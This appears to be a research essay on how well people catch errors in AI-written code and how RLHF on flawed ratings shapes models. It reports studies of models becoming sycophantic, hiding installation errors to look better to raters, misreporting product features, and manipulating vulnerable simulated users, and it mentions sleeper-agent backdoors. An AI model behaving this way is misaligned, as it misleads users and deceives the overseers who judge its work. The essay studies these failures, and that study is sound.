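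Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time but overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. When Kabir and colleagues asked why they had preferred a wrong answer, participants said it was comprehensive and well worded. The researchers had standardised the fonts and code formatting, so visual layout is unlikely to explain the preference.

Time pressure probably contributed. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average. That left roughly two minutes per answer, enough to read it and perhaps try one example.

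The 39% is also a rough figure. Twelve people judged five questions each, for about 60 comparisons. If wrong answers came up in proportion, the figure is based on about 37 judgments, and a true rate anywhere from a quarter to a little over half would fit the data. The result is even less certain because all of those judgments concern the same five answers.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the 52% error rate is a poor guide to current ones. It is harder to guess how the 39% would change, because a better model makes fewer crude mistakes but the ones that remain may be harder to see.

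### Fifty minutes for each review

OpenAI's reviewers had much more time and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues drew them from the contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because the text was not in English or the task was broken.

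To tell which bugs these reviewers missed, OpenAI took answers consisting mainly of Python code from ChatGPT's training data and paid contractors to insert bugs into them.

1. A contractor edited the code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug, as if reporting it in a review.
3. The contractor ran a critic model on the altered code. If the model found the bug too easily, the contractor made it harder to spot. The rule was that the critic should miss it in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not enforce this strictly.

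The paper illustrates the method with a function that creates a number of empty lists. The original builds each list separately with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, and the altered version uses `[[]] * n`. If n is 3, both print three empty lists. But in the altered version all three are the same list, so adding an item to the first also adds it to the others. A reviewer who runs the function and looks at the output will see what the user asked for.

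Other contractors then reviewed the altered programs and wrote critiques, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, both from the GPT-4 family. Finally, contractors compared four critiques at a time without knowing who had written them. They read the description of the planted bug and scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the bug. In the evaluation, nobody scored their own work.

Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The paper shows the detection rates in a bar chart but doesn't print the percentages.

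McAleese and colleagues looked through the human critiques to see why reviewers missed bugs. The biggest reason they give is that people made fewer comments. The second was gaps in knowledge, since some programs used Python libraries the reviewer didn't know. Last, some of the planted bugs were hard to find.

The first of these reasons affects what the comparison means. A reviewer who reports one serious problem and stops is counted as missing the planted bug if it was a different one. Suppose a program has five real problems, one of them planted, and a reviewer knows about all five. Reporting one at random gives a 20% chance of mentioning the planted bug, and reporting four at random gives 80%. CriticGPT made about four comments per critique in its usual setting, so some of its lead may come from longer lists rather than closer reading. The difference matters less for training a model, because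 developers may never hear about a bug that the reviewer leaves out.

OpenAI says that these contractors are typical of those it used to train ChatGPT, which makes their mistakes the relevant ones for preference labels. It does not claim that they represent the best human reviewers, and it says that some people could surely beat the models.

### Planted bugs and natural ones

The planted bugs were more severe than ChatGPT's own bugs and harder for people to find. The contractors tried to make them subtle and kept changing any that a critic found too easily. The human detection rate for planted bugs therefore can't be used to estimate how many of ChatGPT's own bugs the reviewers would miss.

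OpenAI therefore used a second set of programs with natural bugs. For each program, a rater had earlier given ChatGPT's answer a low score and described a clear problem with it. These bugs are likely too easy to find, because a person had already caught every one. Neither set includes natural bugs that the original rater missed, which matter most here.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons on programs with natural bugs and more than 80% on programs with planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that style can sway these preferences, and this was one of their reasons for planting bugs.

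The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug to compare the critiques with, and they agreed most when asked only whether a critique had mentioned that bug. As with the cake pans on LMArena, a question about one checkable fact left less room for general impressions.

### Reviewers with a critic's help

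In another part of the study, contractors started with a critique written by CriticGPT and could edit it freely. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own.

Critiques that people wrote with CriticGPT were much more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, meaning they less often missed a clear and severe problem. They were no more comprehensive than critiques CriticGPT wrote alone, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. People working alone still made the fewest false or trivial complaints. On natural bugs, contractors preferred the joint critiques to unassisted human ones in 60% of comparisons.

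People in these teams seem to have helped mainly by removing some of the critic's mistakes, and they rarely caught what it had missed. If the critic overlooks a bug, a reviewer who starts from its list may be no more likely to find that bug than one working without the critic.

Reviewers also need knowledge to filter out a model's false criticisms. In one example, CriticGPT made two criticisms of a message-encryption program written by a participant in the study by Perry and colleagues. The first was that the name of an imported library could cause a clash with an older, insecure library. The second was that the program threw away an authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient check whether someone has altered the message. The paper's caption states that at least one of these is a hallucinated bug, but not which. The warning about the tag is sound, but reviewers can't check the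 confident claim about the library unless they know how two Python packages with similar names are installed.

The evidence for these teams also depends on the judgment in question, because contractors from the same pool decided whether a critique covered every severe problem and whether it invented any. If none of them noticed a bug, a critique that missed it could still count as comprehensive.

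One experiment avoided this problem by using tests to determine which code was correct, and its results were much less encouraging. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Reading a model's critiques of both solutions did not significantly change their accuracy, which fell sharply as the problems got harder.

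The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. They generated many attempts at each problem to obtain a correct solution, but gave the critic only one attempt at finding the bug. They also used an early critic, so later ones might do better. Still, a critique that contractors rate as thorough doesn't necessarily lead them to the right verdict, and only this experiment measured verdicts directly.

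### Second looks at "flawless" answers

OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever the critique reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate review without critiques, contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

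The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so comparing them doesn't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors.

The published percentages don't show whether the critic reveals errors that unaided reviewers would miss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unaided reviewers would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. The critic flags 200 of the 1,000, and reviewers with critiques mark down 48 of those, or 24%. All 48 could be among the 60 that people would have caught anyway, in which case the critic saved reviewers from reading 800 answers but revealed no new errors. All 48 could also be new discoveries, with no overlap with the 60.

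These answers had no gold labels either. A false critique may have persuaded some contractors to lower a rating, and in the unaided comparison the first rater may sometimes have been right. Even so, when one contractor calls an answer flawless and another finds a serious fault in it, at least one of them is wrong. OpenAI's training data contained hundreds of answers rated "flawless" in which people confirmed an error after a model pointed it out.

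### Model-written reviews in practice

The programs in the CriticGPT study were short and fit in a single block of code. Real projects have many files, and a bug may depend on code far from the line that causes it. OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". OpenAI's newer reviewer can search a whole project and run the code.

OpenAI uses this kind of review on all of its internal pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the shared code), according to Trębacz in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Developers reacted positively to the automated reviews 80% of the time. But this figure reflects approval, so it can't account for bugs that neither the reviewer nor the developer noticed. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, names over-reliance by developers as one of the risks.

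The models behind these reviews improved quickly in 2026. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed, but the models weren't told that there was a bug. They could explore the project before listing their findings in order of severity. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, included the known bug among its top five findings in 47.7% of cases. Claude Opus 5, released in July, did so in 71.9%.

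Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The second figure suggests that a model could have caught many bugs that human reviewers missed. It does not show that models are better reviewers in general, because the test includes only bugs that people eventually found and does not penalize false findings in a model's top five. On private industry code, scores fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Misleading change descriptions and code comments sometimes misled the models, as they might a human reviewer.

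A model that finds more bugs won't necessarily help a person find more. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of model-written reviews. The developers found more minor issues, but no more of the severe ones, and they didn't save time or become more confident. The reviews drew their attention to the places the model commented on, which may have left less attention for the rest of the code.

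Yang and colleagues also describe an industrial study of automated review covering 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many of the comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. Dismissing false alarms leaves reviewers less time to look for problems the model missed.

### Describing the code in plain language

Many people who now use models to write programs can't read code. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, tried translating the code into English so that users could check what it does. A language model's summary might leave out the detail that is wrong, so their system translates most of the code by fixed rules and keeps the order of the steps and their conditions.

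To see how many bugs an English description could reveal, the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for 148 difficult tasks. They collected 191 bugs from DeepSeek and 203 from Claude. Two experienced programmers judged that 156 of DeepSeek's bugs (82%) and 169 of Claude's (83%) were recognisable from the description alone.

The percentages are better understood as a limit on what a very attentive reader could find, not as detection rates. The two programmers could see the failed tests and the error messages, so they already knew that something was wrong and roughly what it was. An ordinary user would have to notice the problem while reading a description that might be correct throughout.

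Reading the code more carefully is sometimes not enough to find a bug. In the study, between 44% and 47% of the recognisable bugs arose because the request left something open and the model made a plausible choice that the tests did not accept. For example, a program might drop records that the user wanted to keep, or return a default value when it should have reported an error. Nothing in such a program looks wrong, so a reviewer can catch the bug only by knowing what the user wanted, and a hired rater who sees only the request may not know.

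Most of the bugs that the description could not reveal involved details of Python, such as which library function to call and what its settings mean. An English description can name the function, but the reader still has to know what it does. A user without programming experience has little chance of noticing such a bug, and even experienced programmers may not know the library, as OpenAI found with its contractors.

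In the full system, a language model compares the description with the original request and highlights lines that may not match. The user then accepts a suggested correction, keeps the line or explains what they meant. After that, automatic tools check the parts that depend on Python. Depending on the setting, between 28.7% and 73.2% of programs passed all their tests at the first attempt, and between 65.4% and 93.5% passed after this process.

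The model's hints, the user's explanations and the automatic checks all contributed to that large improvement, so it does not show how much better people became at finding bugs. For example, a user who answers "I wanted to keep those records" has supplied missing information, even if they would never have spotted the problem without the highlighted line.

### When the number of changes doubles

Experiments like these give each reviewer a fixed set of programs, but at work, the tools that write the code also increase how much of it people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers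 between January 2024 and April 2026.

Output had nearly doubled by April 2026. Over the whole period, the share of pull requests the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The changes also became larger on average, so reviewers had more changes to read and more code in each.

The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting.

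When a reviewer approves code without commenting, they may have read it and found nothing wrong, an automated review may already have raised the obvious points, or they may have hardly looked. The records He and colleagues had of reviewers' activity on the site don't show how carefully anyone read.

Complete trust in AI is unlikely to be the reason programmers approve this code. Yuan and colleagues cite a survey in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. But that 96% could include developers who trust it a great deal, and a reviewer with twice as many changes to check can be suspicious of them all without knowing which one needs an hour of review.

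The company did not see the rise in failures that weaker review might cause. Developers did not revert (undo) merged changes at a higher rate, and fixes after merging also stayed flat. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers were letting through many serious bugs in AI-written code, since at least some of those bugs should have led to reverts or fixes.

However, these figures, like other records of bugs, miss some problems because developers revert or fix only what they notice. AI-written changes rose most steeply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so problems in those changes had about five months to appear before the study ended. A security flaw like the one in the "/safedir" function could stay hidden for much longer, because the program works normally until someone requests the wrong file. Even if the failure rate stays the same, twice as many changes would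 cause about twice as many failures for users.

The company also gave its developers generous access to AI tools and encouraged them to experiment, so a less prepared company might have had more trouble. Because developers chose when to start using the tools, and the researchers could not randomly assign heavier loads to some reviewers, the researchers can show that human review became thinner as AI-written code increased, but not how many more bugs each reviewer missed as a result. The company could measure that by planting harmless bugs in a sample of changes, as OpenAI did, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

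## What does training on such ratings do to a model?

If a developer trains a reward model on the verdicts of a reviewer who misses certain bugs, those oversights can affect every answer written by a model trained with it, not just the programs the reviewer checked. How much harm they do depends on whether correct answers still earn a higher reward than wrong ones.

### How a small bias becomes a habit

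Suppose raters compare a correct but hesitant answer with a wrong but confident one, on a subject they don't know. If confidence sways them and the wrong answer wins 60% of the time, the reward model fits the labels best when it scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405 points.

A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it relies on features that correlated with raters' preferences. If raters preferred confident answers when they couldn't check the facts, the model may reward confidence in all answers.

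Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model that writes the answers, which researchers call the policy. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the quantity that this training tries to maximise as

reward − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved, and λ sets how heavily it counts. For a goal of this form, the ideal solution changes the odds between any two answers by a simple rule:

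new odds = old odds × e^(lead / λ)

Singhal and colleagues normally set λ to 0.04. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, a lead of 0.405 points would make the trained model about 25,000 times as likely to write the wrong answer as the correct one. With λ at 0.12, their stricter setting, the wrong answer would still appear 97% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it moves the model in the same direction. Training on ratings from people who are fooled six times out of ten can therefore produce a model that gives the persuasive wrong answer almost every time.

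### Keeping the best of eight answers

Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect and is easier to work through by hand. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

In a hypothetical example, 30% of a model's answers are correct and 50% are polished, and the two properties are independent. Raters accept 60% of polished wrong answers and 30% of plain wrong ones. The developer scores eight answers in one of three ways and keeps the one with the highest score.

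| What the score rewards | Correct | Polished | False-acceptance rate | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 30% | 50% | 45% | 31.5% |
| Polish only | 30% | 99.6% | 60% | 42% |
| Polish first, correctness breaks ties | 73% | 99.6% | 60% | 16% |
| Correctness first, polish breaks ties | 94% | 78% | 60% | 3.5% |

If the score depends only on polish, the developer nearly always gets a polished answer, because the chance that all eight answers are plain is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. Accuracy stays at 30%, because polish is unrelated to correctness in this example.

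If correctness breaks ties, the developer gets a correct answer whenever at least one of the eight is both polished and correct. Each answer has a 15% chance of being both, so the chance of this is 1 − 0.85⁸, or just under 73%. Even a weak reward for correctness can make a large difference when the developer has many answers to choose from.

The false-acceptance rate rises from 45% to about 60% with all three scores, because nearly every remaining wrong answer is polished. A researcher who measured only this rate would miss that users would encounter more accepted errors with the first score and far fewer with the other two, which also make the model more accurate.

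Accuracy can also fall if polished answers are less likely to be correct than plain ones. Suppose 20% of the polished answers are correct, compared with 40% of the plain ones. The model is still right 30% of the time before selection, but selecting for polish alone lowers that to 20%.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

Raters sometimes can't see everything a model does, for example when it runs commands and shows only a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards in this situation.

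Let G be the true value of everything the model did. The rater sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest and estimates G as G_obs. The rater tends to choose the work with the higher estimate, following the same kind of formula that reward models use. If the same work always looks the same to the rater, RLHF can learn G_obs from unlimited comparisons, apart from a constant that makes no difference. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, although the developer wants the one with the highest average G.

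Lang and colleagues separate the rater's errors by direction. Overestimation is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. Averaged over everything a policy does, this gives

average G_obs = average G + average overestimation − average underestimation

A policy that RLHF wrongly rates as best has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than a truly best policy that RLHF does not rate as best. From the equation, Lang and colleagues prove that the wrongly rated policy must also have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. They call higher overestimation "deceptive inflation", because the policy looks better by misleading the rater. They call lower underestimation "overjustification", because the policy gives up real value to show the rater how well it did.

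In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log of the results. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a failed installation is worth −5, a failure with its error hidden is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or didn't try will value the outcome at −3. Hiding the error therefore looks better than showing it (−3 against −5), although it is worse. Showing the error would look better only if the rater believed that more than five in six empty logs hid a failure.

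Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In another example, an installation normally prints no message when it succeeds. If the rater doubts that the lack of a message means success, RLHF teaches the agent to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

Similar reasoning applies to medical answers, because a rater can read every word of an answer but can't tell whether it is true. The theorem doesn't give the size of the effects, and it assumes unlimited data and a rater whose choices follow the formula exactly. Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational rater who knew how the model behaved would judge it correctly on average. Real raters rarely know this, especially when the model is still changing in training.

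A developer who knew what raters believed about the hidden part could correct for those beliefs. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version that allowed for the rater's limited view found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Even this version can fail when two different actions produce the same log, because the raters' feedback then doesn't show which action they would prefer.

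### Longer answers

Length is easy to count, so researchers can measure how much of a rise in reward comes from it. Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, on three sets of preferences: human comparisons collected for WebGPT, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and dialogues with automatically generated labels. They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band, so any gain that remained could not come from moving to a longer band.

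They also repeated the training with a reward that depended only on answer length and was highest at a chosen target length. Simulated judges built from language models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning.

| Preferences | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins after RLHF | Wins after length-only training |
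|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Automatic labels | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. The share was 15% with a higher λ, which kept the lengths closer.

The judges' preference for longer answers does not fully explain the results of length-only training. On WebGPT questions, this training produced answers that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a higher average length, 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

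The reward model seems to have learned little from the WebGPT comparisons except length. It predicted 61.5% of the preferences, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the training data so that longer answers didn't win more often removed the correlation, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Another adjustment halved the correlation without reducing accuracy, so the dependence on length was partly avoidable.

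WebGPT's contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison and had sources to check. If their verdicts reflected that care, this reward model failed to learn most of it. A more capable reward model might have learned more from the same labels. The experiment did not measure whether answers were true, so it can't show whether the longer ones contained more errors.

### Agreeing with the user

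A model can also win approval by telling users what they already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of an answer being chosen. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

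Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions to test how answers are scored when truth and agreement conflict. For each misconception, they prepared a convincing sycophantic answer that agreed with it, a short correction, and a correction with an explanation. They scored these with the reward model used to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. The sycophantic answer scored higher than the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

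Crowd workers without internet access similarly tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging other people's misconceptions, so they had no belief of their own to defend unless they shared the misconception.

The researchers then ran a much larger version of the best-of-eight exercise, in which they told a model to write sycophantic answers and kept the best of 4,096. For the hardest misconceptions, an ideal scorer that always favours the truth would still have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because no truthful one was available. Claude 2's preference model chose one about 75% of the time, so it often ranked a false answer above a truthful one. Across all the misconceptions, selecting with this preference model still reduced sycophancy, which suggests that it gave some weight to truth.

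Actual training also had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adapt its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it already did both before reinforcement learning began. When the researchers used the same preference model to choose among up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

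In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent before developers trained the models to be assistants, and present in every version afterwards. Some of those later versions had only learned to imitate example answers, so training on preferences cannot be the whole cause. When the user named an alternative, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

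### Claiming to be sure

Confident wording makes people believe an answer, and reward models seem to have learned to favor it too. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by adding a confidence score of 7 to 10 to the end of one copy of an existing answer and a score of 0 to 3 to an identical copy. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the original answer.

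The test isolates stated confidence by putting a bare number at the end of an answer. Typical preference data contain few answers like this, so the reward models were scoring an unfamiliar format. The test also doesn't show that human raters caused the preference, although they are a plausible source.

The effect on trained models is less clear. Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is 90% and it is right 70% of the time, the error is 20 points. They report that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, but their table for Llama3-8B shows the error falling in nine of twelve comparisons.

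A smaller gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become more cautious. On one set of school maths problems, where Llama3-8B wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% after RLHF and its calibration error fell from 44 points to 26. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average stated confidence rose from about 98% to nearly 100%, so the gap narrowed because its answers improved.

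Leng and colleagues reduced the error further by retraining the reward model to favour high confidence in answers people preferred and low confidence in answers they rejected. The method needs no gold labels, but it treats the preferred answer as the better one. If raters chose a fluent error, this training would teach the reward model to favour confidence in that error.

### Losing accuracy, or no longer reporting the truth

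Rater errors can affect a model even without a reward model. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. They first trained each model to imitate the answers raters preferred, then applied one of two methods that learn from the comparisons. After each stage, they tested the models on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed around common misconceptions.

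Accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell by an average of 25%, evidently relative to the original score rather than in percentage points. Most of the drop came from the imitation stage. A preferred answer may still contain errors, and a model that imitates the answer copies those too. However, the models had also gone from continuing text to answering as assistants, and all four are small and old. Both factors may have contributed to the drop.

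A model can also keep its knowledge but stop reporting it accurately. For *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers put a model in the role of a shopping assistant. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The model knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or had no information. Another language model then classified what the assistant had claimed. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

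| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Satisfaction rose at the same time, and more than 80% of answers got the top rating. When the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products, its probabilities suggested that it had mainly become less likely to report the facts, and had not become equally confused about them.

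After training, the model also made more statements that were literally true but misleading, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A rater who checked each sentence would find nothing false in them. These statements harmed customers' choices more than they had before training.

The trained models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It compares ratings given right after a conversation with ratings given once the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. An evaluator who rates the assistant before the product arrives can't reward it for honesty about a missing feature. But the evaluator in this method can be a person or a language model, so we can't tell from the figures how far hired raters would push a model in this direction.

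None of these experiments counted how many wrong answers people accepted before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this in an experiment on reading questions and code, but the interpretation of that experiment is disputed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Many ChatGPT users saw the effects of misdirected training in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

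The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic version. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked, so training could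 favor a change that pleased users too much, and that change could still do well in the trial.

This is evidence about feedback from users, not hired raters. Hired raters judge answers to other people's questions, usually with written instructions. Users have no such instructions and may click thumbs-up because an answer supports their side in an argument. But they know what they wanted, and some find out whether the advice worked. OpenAI does not say how much of its main reward signal came from hired raters, so the episode can't show that hired raters judged answers better than users did.

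Flattery and manipulation also work better on some users than on others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Real users may be harder to identify than simulated ones, and the study doesn't show that ChatGPT did anything similar.

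OpenAI acknowledges that its explanation is also an early assessment. It did not publish a test that added or removed only the new reward, or report whether the updated model made more factual errors. The episode shows that a model can win approval despite a serious fault, but not how much the thumbs-up reward contributed to that fault.

### Rewards for answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can base the reward on an automatic check instead of a rater's judgment. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests, and reward the model only if the answer matches or the code passes. A wrong final answer then gets no reward, however well it reads. This kind of reward is much closer to the last row of the best-of-eight table than to the row for polish alone.

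Companies can combine such checks with human approval. In May 2025, OpenAI said its reward signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Most of the experiments on length, confidence and truthfulness used small models trained on preferences alone, so they probably overstate how much accuracy a 2026 model would lose on maths or code. But OpenAI did not say how much weight each signal gets, and the GPT-4o update shows that adding one reward can weaken the effect of another.

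A check can also miss errors it doesn't test for. Code can pass every test and still open the wrong file, as the "/safedir" function did, and a correct final answer can follow a faulty explanation. Medical advice or a summary of a historical dispute may have no answer key. Training on these tasks still needs some judgment of quality, from people, a reward model that imitates them or another language model. A model could therefore become very accurate at maths while still learning from its other training that confident, agreeable answers score well.

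## Has an experiment shown that training on human approval teaches models to mislead?

In a study published at ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues compared how many wrong answers people accepted from models before and after RLHF, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. After the training, the models persuaded people more often but did the tasks hardly any better. Three other researchers then reran part of the training and argued that faults in the set-up may explain much of this result.

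Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended" by the developers, who wanted correct answers and got persuasive ones. It does not refer to the model's intentions. They use "I-Sophistry" for experiments in which researchers make a model misleading on purpose, by telling it to deceive, training it on bad examples or designing a reward that encourages cheating. In one of these, Hubinger and colleagues built a "sleeper agent", a model that writes insecure code when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Such experiments show that a model can be built to mislead people. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether it also happens under ordinary training, and much of the later dispute is about whether their training was ordinary.

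### Two tasks with known answers

For the reading task, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. They kept two of the four options for each question, the correct one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. An answer counted as correct if the model chose the right option, regardless of how well it argued.

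The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 first learned to imitate 531 example answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder learned to imitate solutions to 2,148 problems. These were the "before" models, which reinforcement learning then turned into the "after" models.

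### Three substitutes for a rater

For the training, Wen and colleagues used three automatic scores that were meant to behave like human raters.

- The task-specific reward model for reading learned from 8,525 examples, using judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study. The judges in that study had no time limit.
- The general reward model for reading learned from 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena.
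- The score for code involved no reward model, because there weren't enough human ratings of programs to train one. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model could pass.

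The two-test score approximated evaluators' verdicts fairly well. It correlated with them at 0.59, almost as closely as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts less closely, at 0.49.

### The raters and their incentives

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and kept 35. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. For the coding task they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. Everyone first judged ten practice items, and before the main experiment the researchers dropped readers who were often wrong, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and programmers who cheated or wrote careless tests.

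Readers had three minutes with the question, both options, the model's answer and the whole passage. At 240 words a minute, the average passage would take about 15 minutes to read, so they could check only parts of it. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Ratings above 50% counted as acceptance, and the rest, including 50% ("unsure"), counted as rejection. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise. Programmers earned $9 if they were certain and right, $1 if they were certain and wrong, and $2 if they were unsure. A programmer with no idea would therefore earn $5 on average by guessing with complete certainty. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability.

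The raters didn't know which model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

### What changed after training

The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset and collected verdicts on the answers from before and after RLHF.

| Training score | Change in approval rate | Raters' error rate, before → after | False-acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
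| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Code, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

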